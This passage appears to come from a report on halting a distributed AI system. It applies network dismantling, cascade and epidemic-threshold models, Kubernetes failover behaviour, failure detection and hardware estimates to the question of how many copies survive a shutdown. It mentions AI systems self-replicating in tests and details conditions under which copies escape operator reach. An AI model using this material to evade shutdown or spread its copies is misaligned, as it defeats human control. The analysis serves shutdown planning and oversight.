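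*Network dismantling* (Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues, 2016) soon improved on this result with an algorithm that broke the same Twitter network of 532,000 users into pieces smaller than 1,000 by removing 3.4 percent of users. Morone and Makse's method needed to remove 5.6 percent. The newer algorithm first removes nodes until no loops are left. Because the remaining network has no loops, splitting it into pieces of 1,000 nodes or fewer takes at most one further removal per 1,001 nodes. Finally, the algorithm puts back nodes whose return would not enlarge the pieces much.

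Braunstein and colleagues also estimated the smallest possible breaking set in large random networks. It contains about 17.5 percent of the nodes at a mean degree of 3.5 and 27.9 percent at a mean degree of 5. Removing nodes at random would take 71 and 80 percent, respectively. Finding the smallest set in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, like the interdiction problems for fully known layouts.

The two groups disagreed about which nodes matter. Morone and Makse emphasized nodes with few links of their own but many hubs around them. Braunstein and colleagues found a very large number of breaking sets that were almost equally small, and they could replace any poorly connected node in a set without making the set much larger. They argued that it makes more sense to judge the set as a whole than to rank its members. If they are right, a planner who can't reach one of these poorly connected machines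 can usually find another set of about the same size that doesn't include it.

*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, November 2026) compared 30 dismantling methods on 185 real networks with up to 1.69 million nodes. A network counted as broken when its largest piece held no more than 10 percent of the original nodes. The table gives the share of nodes that each method had to remove from the median network, and how many machines that share would be in a network of 10,000.

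| Order of removal | Share removed | Machines still on, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 2,270 |
| Most connected first, using the original map | 20.0% | 8,000 |
| Most connected first, recounting after each removal | 16.1% | 8,390 |
| CoreHD or BPD, two methods that target loops | 10.7% | 8,930 |

CoreHD strips away dead ends until only the nodes on loops, or on routes between loops, are left. Then it removes the most connected one and repeats the process. Both CoreHD and BPD had median running times below two seconds. Machine-learning methods did not consistently beat them, and FINDER, the only machine-learning method that finished on all 185 networks, needed to remove 15.3 percent of the nodes. All the methods start from a complete map of the network. For a large AI system, making that map is likely to be much harder than computing which machines to remove.

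None of the fast methods comes with a guarantee. *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (2026) explains that a removal can do more damage late in the process than early on, so the usual mathematical guarantee for methods that pick the best next step does not apply. *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) found that near-optimal removal of links makes the giant component vanish abruptly in networks with very different structures. A team carrying out such a plan might therefore see most of the network still connected until shortly before the end, and might achieve little if it had to stop early.

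### Whether the internet fits these models

The results on targeted removal assume that the machines with the most links hold the network together. John Doyle and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology disputed this for the internet's routers, the devices that pass traffic along. According to the news report *Another view of the Internet's fragility* (2005), they found that the internet at this level lacks most of the features that scale-free models predict. They argued that a router can handle many slow links or a few fast ones, so the routers with the most links tend to be at the edge of the network, where they connect individual customers. The core consists of fast routers with relatively few links. Removing a router with the most links would then cut off its own customers and leave everyone else connected.

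The objectors had made this case since 2004, when excitement about scale-free networks was at its height, as they recalled in *Lessons from “A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet’s router-level topology”* (2019). A contributor to a network operators' mailing list agreed that the scale-free model fails for the internet, but he had seen no refutation of experiments on measured router data, in which the network did not degrade gracefully after its hubs failed. He added that flawed sampling might have distorted those data.

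Albert and colleagues used a map of links between separately run networks, so an objection about routers does not directly overturn their figure of 3 percent. But the objection shows that two networks can respond very differently to the same removals, depending on where the hubs sit, even if their machines have the same numbers of links. So a planner who knows only how many links each machine has can't be sure which to remove first.

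### Networks that depend on each other

Networks can break up much sooner if they depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need the stations' electricity. In the paper's model, each node has one partner in the other network, and it works only if its partner works and it belongs to its own network's giant component.

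Suppose some computers fail. Their partner power stations fail too, which splits the power network. Stations outside its giant component also stop, so the computers that depend on them go down and the computer network splits further. The failures pass back and forth until the remaining nodes are stable or none are left.

Buldyrev and colleagues found that two linked random networks with the same mean degree collapse completely once the share of nodes that survive the initial removal falls below 2.4554 divided by the mean degree. With a mean degree of 4, removing about 39 percent of one network's nodes is enough, compared with 75 percent for an unlinked network. The collapse is also sudden. Under random removal, the giant component of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing, as *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains. In the two linked networks, about 31 percent of the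 nodes still work just before the threshold, and none work just past it. Hubs no longer help against random failures, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

A small number of removals may not halt an AI system through such a cascade, because the result comes partly from the rule that nodes outside the giant component stop working. In *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues (2016) replaced it with a milder rule, under which a node keeps working as long as its fragment has at least *s* members. The collapse is still abrupt when *s* is 3 or more, but when *s* is 2 the decline is gradual and the threshold for a mean degree of 4 goes back up to 75 percent. If a machine can work entirely alone, each removal stops one partner in the other network and the failures spread no further.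 A cascade would hardly affect an AI copy that fits on one machine and has its own power supply, while hospitals and telephone networks nearby might lose service.

### Fragments that keep running

A network loses its large-scale connection at the percolation threshold, but its machines can keep computing well past that point. Baran's measure treated small isolated groups as ineffective, which made sense for stations that had to act together. But an isolated group of machines that holds a complete copy of an AI model can still run it.

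Under the usual definitions, a broken network can still contain large connected pieces. Under the 10 percent rule that Yang and colleagues used, a network of 10,000 machines counts as broken even if one piece still has 1,000 of them. Cirigliano and colleagues used a stricter limit, the square root of the network's size, which still allows pieces of almost 100 machines. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 can run on a single server of the right kind, so 100 such servers could run 100 copies.

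Di Muro and colleagues give a formula for the sizes of fragments in a random network. If 7,500 machines are removed at random from the network of 10,000 with an average of 4 connections per machine, the formula predicts that about 920 of the remaining 2,500 will be connected to no others. Whether a fragment can still run the AI system depends on how many machines a copy needs.

| Machines needed for one copy | What the 2,500 remaining machines can run |
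|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 copies |
| 8 | At least one copy in each of about 32 fragments |
| 1,000 | Almost certainly nothing |

Removing more machines at random helps only slowly. After 90 percent have been removed, the formula still predicts about one fragment with eight or more machines. If each copy needs only one machine, stopping the system completely requires removing all 10,000 machines, whatever the percolation threshold.

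Breaking up a network efficiently is a poor way to halt its machines, unless they depend on each other to work. Random removal has to switch off 77 percent of the machines to break up the median network, so it also stops most of the computation. CoreHD needs to remove only about 11 percent, which leaves about 89 percent running.

### Systems that need many machines in contact

The threshold is still the right measure for systems that need a large connected network. Examples include a training run in which thousands of machines constantly exchange results, a very large model split across many sites, and a group of agents that can do damage only by coordinating. For these systems, breaking the network into small pieces ends the activity even though most machines are still on.

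Such systems usually stop before the threshold, because the giant component becomes too small for them. In the random network with a mean degree of 4, a job that needs 5,000 of the 10,000 machines in contact can't continue after random removal of about 42 percent, while one that needs 1,000 lasts until about 70 percent. *Percolation Thresholds for Robust Network Connectivity* (2020) adds that a giant component close to the threshold may break after a few more failures. Long routes between surviving machines could also make a training run too slow to be useful well before its last connections fail.

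Stopping a job in this way does not erase what the machines have stored. If they saved their progress and someone restores enough of the links, the job can resume from where it stopped.

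## What happens when stopped copies can be restarted

When stopped copies can be restarted, a shutdown has to stop copies faster than they come back, so its speed matters as much as the number of copies it stops.

### Software that replaces lost copies

Large services use an orchestrator, a program in the control plane, to start and replace copies. The documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used open-source orchestrator, describes two levels of recovery. The kubelet, a small program on each machine, restarts software that fails there. Controllers in the control plane replace whole copies, on other machines if necessary, to maintain the number that the operator specified. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat, which turns on the heating whenever the room is colder than the setting. Stopping a copy doesn't change the specified number, so a controller starts a replacement.

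In the running example, suppose a single orchestrator manages all 18 clusters and has an instruction to keep 18 copies running. If someone kills all 18 copies at once, 18 new ones will be running a few minutes later. If someone instead changes the number in the instruction to zero, the orchestrator removes the copies itself. This takes one change, or three if each of the three cloud companies runs its own orchestrator. Attacking the orchestrator is a poor alternative because copies that are already running don't need it, and Kubernetes lets operators build a control plane in which another part takes over if a controller fails.

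Cutting network connections can increase the number of running copies. According to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, machines that lose contact with the orchestrator keep running their copies because no command to stop can reach them. With AWS's settings, if fewer than 55 percent of the machines in a zone are unreachable, the orchestrator waits 40 seconds and then another five minutes before it starts replacements on healthy machines. Suppose a zone has 100 machines with one copy each, and someone disconnects 40 of them. If the healthy machines have room, 140 copies may be running six minutes later, 40 of them out of the operator's reach. If someone disconnects 60 instead, the orchestrator starts no replacements, and all 100 copies keep running.

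According to the AWS guide, a machine that restarts while disconnected from the control plane can't get the list of copies to run, so it starts none. After a power cut alone, a machine's copies can restart as soon as the power returns, but disconnecting the machine before cutting its power keeps them off until someone restores the connection. The exception is a type of copy called a static pod, which the kubelet can start without the control plane. The orchestrator may also have started replacements elsewhere.

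### When each copy can start another

Copies can also return without an orchestrator if running copies can start new ones. In controlled tests, some AI systems have made working copies of themselves on other machines. The simplest way to model this regrowth is as a linear birth-death process. Each running copy starts another at an average rate of *b* per hour, and the people trying to halt the system stop each copy at an average rate of *d* per hour.

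If *b* is at most *d*, all the copies eventually disappear. If *b* is larger, they may or may not. *Advancing Mathematical Epidemiology and Chemical Reaction Network Theory via Synergies Between Them* gives the standard result, which has a short derivation. Let *q* be the probability that one copy and everything descended from it eventually disappear. The first event is either a stop, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or a new start, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). After a start there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². So

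$$q = \frac{d}{b+d} + \frac{b}{b+d}\,q^2$$

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*, and the smaller one is correct. With *n* copies at the start, all *n* lines have to die out, so the probability that the system disappears is

$$\left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^{n} \quad \text{when } b > d$$

With *b* = 1.2 and *d* = 1, the team stops copies almost as fast as new ones start. A single copy then disappears 83 percent of the time, but a system of 18 copies disappears only about 4 percent of the time.

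Suppose the team begins with a simultaneous cut that stops each of the 18 copies with probability 0.95. An original copy and all its descendants then disappear with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.83, or about 0.992, and the whole system disappears with probability 0.992<sup>18</sup>, or about 86 percent. The team still stops individual copies no faster than before, but it usually has at most one or two left after the first cut. The table compares the two approaches when *d* is one stop per copy per hour.

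| New copies started per copy per hour | Chance of a halt with gradual stops only | Chance of a halt with a simultaneous first cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 92% |
| 1.2 | 4% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.07% | 74% |
| 2.0 | 0.0004% | 63% |

As regrowth gets faster still, the last column falls toward 40 percent, the chance that the first cut alone stops all 18 copies.

Stopping copies only as fast as they start is also a bad plan, even though the model predicts that they will eventually disappear. If both rates are one per hour per copy and the system begins with 18 copies, there is a 16 percent chance that at least one copy is still running after 100 hours, and the average time until all copies are gone is infinite. If each copy starts a new one only every two hours on average, and the stopping rate is unchanged, there is a 94 percent chance that all copies are gone within ten hours.

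*Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, a paper on infectious disease, states two assumptions behind the formula: the supply of hosts is large, and the lines descended from different hosts are independent. For AI copies, the first assumption means that a free machine is always available for a new copy, which is plausible for a small model but much less so for one that needs a whole server of scarce chips. The second fails if one event, such as cancelling a shared password, affects every line at once. The formula also assumes that both rates are constant, although a real team may get faster with practice.

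In the model, a system with no running copies stays shut down, which may be the model's least realistic feature. An orchestrator can start a new copy when none is running, and so can anyone who has the weights on a disk. To prevent repeated restarts, a team has to change the orchestrator's instruction in the first case and get hold of the weights in the second.

### When copies can restart only certain machines

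Copies can't multiply forever if the number of machines is fixed. Suppose the 18 clusters of the running example are the only ones that can run the model, and any running cluster can restart any stopped one. Eventually all 18 will happen to be off at once and the system will be gone, but the wait can be very long. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008), a paper on computer viruses, notes that it might be "time equivalent to the age of the universe". If each running cluster stops once an hour on average, the wait for the 18 clusters depends on how quickly one running cluster would restart the other 17.

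| Restarts per hour by a single running cluster | Average time until all 18 are off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours |
| 2 | 3 days |
| 3 | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 6 years |

The time grows so quickly because the number of running clusters settles where stops and restarts balance, which is at about 14 clusters with four restarts per hour. To reach zero from there, stops have to outnumber restarts by 14, and the further the number falls, the more stopped clusters there are to restart. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley analyze this as a gambler's ruin problem in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (2005). In such a problem, a player with a small stake bets repeatedly until the stake runs out or reaches a target. Suppose the next event is twice as likely to be a restart as a stop whenever fewer than *m* copies are running. Each time the number drops to *m* − 1, the chance that it reaches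 zero before returning to *m* is 1 in (2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1). That is 1 in 1,023 when *m* is 10, and about 1 in a million when *m* is 20.

In a larger system, each machine may be able to restart only some of the others. The map that matters here shows who has permission to start copies where, and it may look nothing like the map of cables. Mathematicians write such a map as a table of ones and zeros called an adjacency matrix, with a one wherever two machines can restart each other. If a running machine restarts each stopped neighbor at rate *β*, and the team stops each running machine at rate *d*, the copies die out quickly when

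$$\frac{\beta}{d} < \frac{1}{\lambda_1}$$

where *λ*<sub>1</sub> is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches certain lists of numbers. In this case it has a concrete meaning: as *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) explains, the number of possible routes through a network grows by a factor of about *λ*<sub>1</sub> with each extra step. The product *βλ*<sub>1</sub> therefore plays the same part as *b* in the simpler model.

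Chakrabarti and colleagues derived this threshold by assuming that whether one machine is running is independent of whether its neighbors are. Ganesh and colleagues did without that assumption and proved that, below the threshold, the average time until all *n* machines are off is at most

$$\frac{\ln n + 1}{d - \beta\lambda_1}$$

With *d* at one per hour and *βλ*<sub>1</sub> at one half, this limit is about 8 hours for 18 machines and only 30 hours for a million. The size of the network matters little if a team can stop every machine at that rate, although keeping up the rate on a million machines would be an enormous job.

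The threshold depends heavily on which machines can restart which others. *Epidemics models in Networks* gives the eigenvalue *λ*<sub>1</sub> as *k* when every machine has *k* neighbors, and as √*m* when one central machine has *m* neighbors that link only to it. If each of the 18 clusters can restart all the others, *λ*<sub>1</sub> is 17. If one central cluster can restart the other 17 and they can restart only the central one, it is about 4.1. If each cluster can restart only the two others in its region, it is 2. When every cluster can restart all the others, a team that stops each cluster once an hour is below the threshold only if each permission leads to less than one restart every 17 hours. In the regional layout, the limit is one restart every two hours. Removing permissions to start copies in other regions can therefore help as much as making the team about eight times faster.

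*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that regrowth is easier to sustain when machines are well connected, because the network's largest eigenvalue can be as high as the largest number of neighbors any machine has. But Ganesh and colleagues show that copies on a large network with one central machine die out quickly even when the restart rate is a fixed multiple of the threshold. The threshold is therefore more reliable for showing that a stopping rate is high enough than for showing that it is too low.

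Sometimes a stopped machine can't be used again, for instance if its owner has wiped it and closed the security hole. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié find that the same eigenvalue matters in this case. If the outbreak starts small and the stopping rate is above *βλ*<sub>1</sub>, the total number of machines it ever reaches also stays small.

### Stopping copies one at a time or all at once

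In the models so far, a copy's chance of being stopped doesn't depend on how many copies there are, but a real team can stop only so many at a time. Suppose the team can stop 20 copies an hour, while each copy starts one new copy an hour and free machines are plentiful. Starting from 10 copies, the team stops them all 99.5 percent of the time. From 18 copies it succeeds 70 percent of the time, and from 30 only 2 percent. Once there are more than 20 copies, new ones appear faster than the team can remove them, so a delay of an hour or so at the beginning can determine whether the team succeeds.

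The order of the stops matters too when copies can restart only their neighbors. Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2015), in *When is a network epidemic hard to eliminate?*, use the example of machines in a line. If a team works from one end to the other, there is always just one link between a stopped machine and a running one, so a restart can happen only across that link. If the team stopped every second machine instead, restarts could happen across almost every link.

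A network's CutWidth is the largest number of links between stopped and running machines that a team must face at any one time if it stops the machines in the best possible order. A line of machines has a CutWidth of 1. Eighteen clusters that can all restart each other have a CutWidth of 81, because when half are stopped, each of the nine stopped clusters can be restarted by any of the nine still running.

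An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *An efficient curing policy for epidemics on graphs* (2014), gives a policy that finishes quickly when the CutWidth is small. The team follows a good order and returns to it whenever a restart interrupts. The guarantee requires a stopping rate, measured in units of the restart rate of one link, of at least four times the CutWidth. The rate must also meet a minimum that grows with the logarithm of the number of machines, which is 319 for a line of 1,000 machines and 638 for a line of a million. The 2015 paper proves that, for networks whose CutWidth grows in proportion to their size, the expected time to finish grows exponentially with the number of machines if the team's capacity is too far below the CutWidth, whatever the team does.

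This policy needs perfect and immediate information about which machines are running. *The Cost of Uncertainty in Curing Epidemics* (Hoffmann and Caramanis, 2017) shows that in a network shaped like a branching tree, even if the team can test any machine with 99 percent accuracy in a fixed time, no fixed multiple of the CutWidth is enough to finish in a reasonable time as the tree grows. If the team acts on every alarm at once, it wastes effort on machines that are already off, but if it waits for more evidence, a real restart near the root can spread into branches it has already cleared. The proof concerns very large trees and has little bearing on 18 clusters, but it is a reason not to plan a long campaign around slightly unreliable reports.

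A simultaneous cut avoids these problems, because no running copy is left to restart the others. The faster the copies regrow, the closer together the cuts have to be. Suppose each of 18 copies starts an average of 1.2 new ones an hour, on machines that aren't on the team's list, and the team cuts off the 18 at even intervals, with every cut working. If the cuts take ten seconds altogether, there is a 97 percent chance that no new copy has started by the end. If they take a minute, the chance is 84 percent, and if they take ten minutes, 17 percent.

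*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an early experiment at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto with programs that ran in several parts on different machines. When one part stopped responding, the others found an idle machine and loaded a replacement. One night a small test went wrong, probably because a copy of the program had become corrupted, and in the morning Shoch and Hupp found dozens of crashed machines. Whenever they restarted one, the program took it over and crashed it again. They couldn't tell which machines were still running the program, and some were in locked rooms. They had built in an emergency stop, a single message broadcast over the network that would stop every part. It worked, leaving 100 crashed machines around the building.

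The message worked because every part could still receive it and contained the code to act on it. Disconnecting parts of the network first would have been a mistake. Shoch and Hupp found that if someone unplugged the link between the halves of a two-part program, each half treated the other as dead and loaded a replacement. After the link came back, there were two complete programs.

### Why silence does not prove a halt

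To the rest of the network, a disconnected machine looks the same as a stopped one. So does a slow machine if messages can take any length of time to arrive, because a reply could still come after any wait. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that, as a result, no procedure without random choices can guarantee that machines in such a network reach agreement if even one of them may stop without warning.

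Engineers get around this with timeouts, and Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg worked out in 1996 how reliable these have to be. Timeouts eventually flag every stopped machine, but they can also flag machines that are still running. Chandra and Toueg showed that the machines can still reach agreement as long as most of them keep working and, after some point, at least one working machine is never flagged. This is reliable enough for running a service but not for confirming a halt, because even one machine wrongly flagged as stopped may still be running a complete copy.

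Kubernetes has this problem in everyday use. When a machine becomes unreachable, Kubernetes eventually lists its copies as "Terminating", although they may be running normally. An operator can force the deletion of such a copy, but *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* warns that this removes the record without waiting for confirmation that the copy has stopped. Kubernetes can then start a replacement under the same name, and both may run at once. The documentation advises operators to wait for the connection to return, or to delete the machine's record only after confirming that the machine is dead, for instance because it has no power. During a shutdown, an operator who force-deleted unreachable copies could see none listed while several were still running.

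How strongly silence indicates that a machine is off depends on how often a running machine would also be silent. Suppose each attempt to shut down one of 18 clusters works 95 percent of the time, and a running cluster fails to answer a check 20 percent of the time for unrelated reasons. If all 18 clusters are silent, the chance that at least one is still running is 17 percent. If the team cut every network connection before the check, running clusters would be silent too, and the chance would be 60 percent, the same as before the check. A team that plans to isolate a system and then halt it therefore needs another way to check whether the machines are on.

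Computer scientists have designed algorithms that detect when a computation spread over many machines has finished. In one family, a controller gives the first machine a credit of 1. Whenever a machine sends another a request for work, it includes part of its credit, and when it finishes, it returns the rest to the controller. For example, the first machine might pass 1/2 to a second, which passes 1/4 to a third. Once the controller has received 1/2 from the first machine and 1/4 from each of the others, it has the full credit back, so no machine is still working and no request is in transit.

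This reasoning holds only if every message arrives and every machine follows the rules. If a machine crashes while holding credit, the total never returns to 1, so the controller can't confirm a halt that has happened. This is inconvenient but safe. A copy that someone started outside the scheme is more dangerous, because it holds no credit and the total can reach 1 while it is still running. These algorithms therefore suit an operator who controls every copy and wants to know when the last one has finished. For stolen or unlisted copies, the operator needs evidence from outside the system, such as a building's power meter readings or an in-person check of the machine. Designers can reduce the need for such evidence with fencing, which forces a suspect machine off, or leases, which make a copy's permission to run expire.

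## Measurements of the internet and of the computers that can run large models

The calculations so far have used simplified or invented numbers for networks, machines and copies, but researchers have measured many of the real values. Their results suggest that isolating a large AI system would take a great many cuts to the network, and that the number of places that could host a copy depends mainly on the model's size.

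### How researchers map the internet

The internet consists of more than 75,000 separately run networks, including those of phone companies, universities and cloud companies. Their routers announce to neighboring networks which addresses they can reach. Monitoring projects record these announcements, and researchers infer from them which networks are linked. *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues, 2022) used about 275 million routes recorded over five days. Other researchers use traceroute, a tool that identifies the routers along a path one after another, or copy the maps that network companies publish.

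A map of the internet from August 2025 has a dense core of 9,068 networks with more than 420,000 links, or about 93 links per network on average, according to *The Landscape of Fairness* (2025). Under the formula from percolation theory, about 99 percent of these networks would have to be removed at random before the core broke up, so accidents alone are very unlikely to break it up.

Many networks connect to each other through shared equipment at internet exchange points. Kirci, Mishra and Vanbever (2025), in *Five Blind Men and the Internet*, found 1,065 exchange points in a public registry in January 2023. Europe had 35 percent of them, North America and the Asia-Pacific region had 21 percent each, and Africa and the Middle East together had 9 percent. About half of all countries had only one, and 50 countries had none. The total is approximate because registration is voluntary and some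 of the listed exchange points may have closed.

*Global Internet public peering capacity of interconnection* (2022) found that six big technology companies were each present at between 95 and 226 internet exchange points. Isolating one of these companies would require disconnecting it at every one of its exchange points and also cutting its private links.

### Where traffic and hosting are concentrated

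Some countries rely on far fewer connections. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues used 2020 data to study 75 countries that mostly buy their outside connections from other networks. These countries have about a billion internet users in total. Each network's score was the estimated share of a country's addresses that receive incoming traffic through it. Addresses several steps away from the network counted for less, because unseen backup routes are more likely there. The top network scored 35 percent in the median country and over 40 percent in 34 countries.

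Traceroute measurements show a similar dependence on geography. In *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025), between 42 and 81 percent of the measured routes from three countries in one region passed through the same foreign country.

A government in a country like these could cut off much of its outside traffic with a handful of orders. That would isolate AI copies on each side of the border from users on the other side, but it would not stop any copy from running.

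Hosting concentration varies just as widely between countries. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) reports that the leading company serves 60 percent of popular websites in one highly concentrated country and 14 percent in the least concentrated. These figures cover only the company that answers visitors' requests. Many websites put a protection service in front of their own servers, and outsiders can't see who runs the machines behind it. If such a service dropped a customer, the customer's site might become unreachable at its usual address while its servers kept running.

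### Removing connections from measured maps

Bitcoin, the digital currency, is a useful comparison for an AI system with many copies because thousands of computers around the world run its software and none is essential. In *Bitcoin Under Stress*, Wu and Neumueller (2026) simulated how undersea cable failures would affect these computers. Their map covers 225 countries, linked by 354 cable connections and 325 land connections. In each trial, they removed some of the cables, found the largest group of countries still in contact, and counted every Bitcoin computer outside it as lost. They ran 1,000 trials for each share of cables removed, using data for every year from 2014 to 2025.

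When cables failed at random, between 72 and 92 percent of them had to fail, depending on the year, before more than 10 percent of the Bitcoin computers lost contact. Targeting the cables on the most routes between countries lowered that threshold to 20 percent, and targeting the networks that host the most Bitcoin computers lowered it to 5 percent of routing capacity. Real accidents support the finding about random failures, since 87 percent of 68 verified cable faults affected fewer than 5 percent of the computers.

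The simulation never removes land connections, so it can't show what it would take to isolate every country. Its 10 percent mark, like the percolation threshold, measures lost contact, not whether computers have stopped running. By 2025, 64 percent of the computers in the data used Tor, a network that hides their location, so someone who had to switch off all of them would not know where most of them were.

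Lang, Roughan and Ye (2026) studied a single country in more detail in *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model*. They combined the published maps of six network companies, covering 13 cities and towns. Companies that seem independent often lay their cables along the same road or railway, so the researchers identified 51 stretches of shared route and assumed that all the cables on a stretch would fail together. Nine of the 51 stretches carried cables from all six companies.

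They then removed each stretch by itself, and every possible pair together. No single failure cut any city off from the rest, although two split an individual company's network. Of the 1,275 pairs, 111 split at least one company's network, but only 15 (1.2 percent of all pairs) cut off a city completely. In the other 96 cases, traffic could cross to another company's cables at an exchange point. They assumed that companies would always carry each other's traffic this way, which commercial agreements may not allow.

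### What the maps leave out

Maps based on route announcements miss many backup links, because routers announce only the routes they prefer. These maps can therefore make a network look easier to break than it is. *The missing links in the BGP-based AS connectivity maps*, an early study of this problem, compared such a map with a fuller one. Both split into disconnected pieces once the best-connected 5 percent of networks were removed, but the fuller map stayed better connected until then.

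Kirci and colleagues could measure only the public traffic at exchange points, so their data also omit private links between two companies. Both removal studies cover only cables, so a site with a satellite dish could stay in contact after every cable on the map had failed.

One spare link can matter a great deal because an AI system's text needs very little capacity. A model that writes 50 tokens (word pieces) a second produces about 200 bytes a second, far less than a phone call uses. A link too slow for video would still let an operator or another AI agent send the model instructions and receive its answers.

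*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* points out that a map of separately run networks does not show physical equipment, so physical attacks on its nodes make little sense. One node may represent a company with equipment on several continents. Bankruptcy or a regulator's order could still remove that whole network at once, so these maps are more relevant to legal shutdowns than to physical ones.

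### Why running a model takes less hardware than training it

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which is about 2,000 servers with eight chips each. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, use this training run as an example of conventional training. A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights. At eight bits per parameter, the finished model takes up about 405 gigabytes, so it can run on a single server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory.

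Most of the difference comes from the amount of text. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Learning from a token takes roughly three times as much computation as producing one, because training also requires a backward pass through all the model's layers to calculate corrections. The same computation could therefore produce about 3.3 trillion tokens, or 3.3 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Developers spread training over thousands of chips to finish within months, but one copy of the model can run on far fewer because it doesn't have to produce billions of answers by a deadline.

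Training also takes more memory per parameter than running a model. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, including the corrections and running averages, whereas a compressed model can run with half a byte. For 72 billion parameters, that is 1.15 terabytes for training and 36 gigabytes for running.

On shutdowns, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the sites that could run an AI system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

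### How many places could host a copy

The research group Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The table uses that figure for a rough estimate based only on memory, treating each equivalent as one H100 with 80 gigabytes and allowing at most one copy per chip.

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Enough hardware for one copy | Copies the 2025 stock could hold |
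|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | One gaming graphics card | 15.7 million, plus personal computers |
| 72 billion | 36 GB | One H100, or two 24 GB graphics cards | 15.7 million |
| 405 billion | About 200 GB | Four H100s | 3.9 million |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | About 1.5 TB | Eight B300s, or about 32 H100s | 490,000 |

The number of sites is harder to estimate because no public register lists them. The largest held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, just under 2 percent of the total, so the stock must fill at least 53 sites. If every site had exactly 32 H100s, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3, there would be 490,000 sites. The actual number is somewhere in between. If only 1 percent of the stock is in groups of 32, about 4,900 possible hosts would remain after a shutdown of all the larger sites.

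Four servers with eight H100s each draw about 40 kilowatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings could supply, so groups of that size are easy to overlook. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a recent gaming computer, so counting the sites that could run one makes little sense.

Model size also affects how fast copies can spread to new hosts. Epoch AI gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that rate, sending the weights of the smallest model in the table takes about nine minutes, and sending those of Kimi K3 takes more than two days. A data center's connection would be much faster, and a host that already has the weights on disk needs no transfer.

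### Training over ordinary internet links

Chips in a conventional training run exchange their results after every step, so developers put them close together. According to Epoch AI, training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces the traffic by letting each site train alone for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. Later methods also compress the changes.

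Several groups have now trained models over the internet.

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 at once, with eight H100s each | 82% of the time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, with at least eight B200s each | 94.5% of the time spent computing |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 over 40 days, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 63% of the output of a data center per unit of computing power |

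Covenant-72B needed no more than 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a network of one gigabit per second. Compression does much to make training over slow connections practical. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026), an 800-million-parameter model trained more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit links than over a data-center network. With compressed traffic, it trained almost as fast as it did over the data-center network.

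Some of these systems are also hard to interrupt. Pluralis-8B, the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, maintained its speed through 607 departures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, divides a run among independent groups of chips that never wait for each other. With simulated failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, eight groups used 88 percent of their capacity for useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional run that can shrink and regrow. The largest model in these experiments had 9 billion parameters.

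Briefly cutting the links between sites may also do little to stop a training run. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites training a tiny model with 22,000 parameters. The final error rose by less than 1 percent when the sites missed 2 percent of their exchanges, and by 16 percent when long outages made them miss about a quarter. Large models may behave differently, but the result suggests that ending such a run requires keeping the links down.

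The design of a training run determines where it can be stopped. Each of the 70 or more participants in Covenant-72B held the complete model and could have kept a working copy. Each participant in Pluralis-8B held only one of the model's seven stages, and the run needed all seven. If all 330 participants had been online at once and spread evenly across the stages, removing the roughly 47 in any one stage would have left it with no machines except any that the organizers ran themselves. A central service also decided who could join and assigned newcomers to stages that were short of machines, so closing it would have prevented the run from replacing the machines it lost.

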